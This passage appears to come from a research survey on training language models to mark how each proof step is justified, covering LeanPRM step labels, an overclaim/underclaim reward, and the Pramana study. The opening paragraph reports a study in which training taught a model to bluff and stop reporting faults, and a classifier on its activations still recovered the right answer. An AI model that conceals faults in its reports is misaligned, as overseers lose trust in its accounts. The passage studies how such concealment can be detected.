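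A model that stops reporting a fault may still represent it internally. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a model on one set of logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations. After training taught the model to bluff, the classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's activations. This suggests a way to check a model's reports without relying on its wording, at least when the model represented the right answer before training. It would not reveal a gap that the model never represented.

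### Labels for single steps

All these rewards apply to a whole proof or answer, whereas marks apply to individual steps. Very little work trains models to label the basis for each of their own steps. The most developed work on step labels trains models that read proofs rather than models that write them.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs. A Claude model wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean code. It did not see Lean's response, so its mistakes stayed in. Every sentence before the first failure was labelled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A second model removed cases where only the code was at fault. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation.

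They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the labels from the prose alone. On 200 test proofs, training raised the share it labelled correctly at every step from 48.2 to 74.7 per cent. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, reached 60.3 per cent, and four leading commercial models scored between 71.7 and 80.3 per cent without special training. The labels are imperfect. When Claude Opus 5 checked 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it judged 13 sound.

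For a proof with an error, most of the reward depends on

share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect.

If a proof contains both sorts of step, a model that gives every step the same label scores zero on this product. One could reward an author's marks in a similar way:

(1 − overclaim rate) × (1 − underclaim rate).

The invented 20-step solution, with an overclaim rate of 4/6 and an underclaim rate of 1/14, would score 1/3 × 13/14, or about 0.31. A solution that put "therefore" before every step would score zero, as would one that hedged every step.

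Such a reward needs labels for what each step is based on, which Lean's labels don't provide. A step worded as "this pattern suggests" and one worded as "therefore" fail in the same way if the code can't prove the claim. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also removed flawed proofs in which the failing step contains an explicit mention of its error. That makes sense for training a model to find hidden errors, but a model that writes proofs could learn from those steps to be open about its own errors.

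The closest attempt to train a model to report gaps in its own proofs is small. *Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) draws on Navya-Nyaya, an Indian school of logic that recognises four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. The last three correspond roughly to deduction, analogy and appeals to known results. Sathish trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 55 logic problems. The solutions name the source of each piece of evidence and end by stating whether the conclusion is established knowledge or a hypothesis that still needs checking. On ten test problems, the model got every answer right but followed the full format in only four. Neither figure measures whether it named its sources accurately, and logic puzzles with definite answers give a model few chances to mark anything as a hypothesis.
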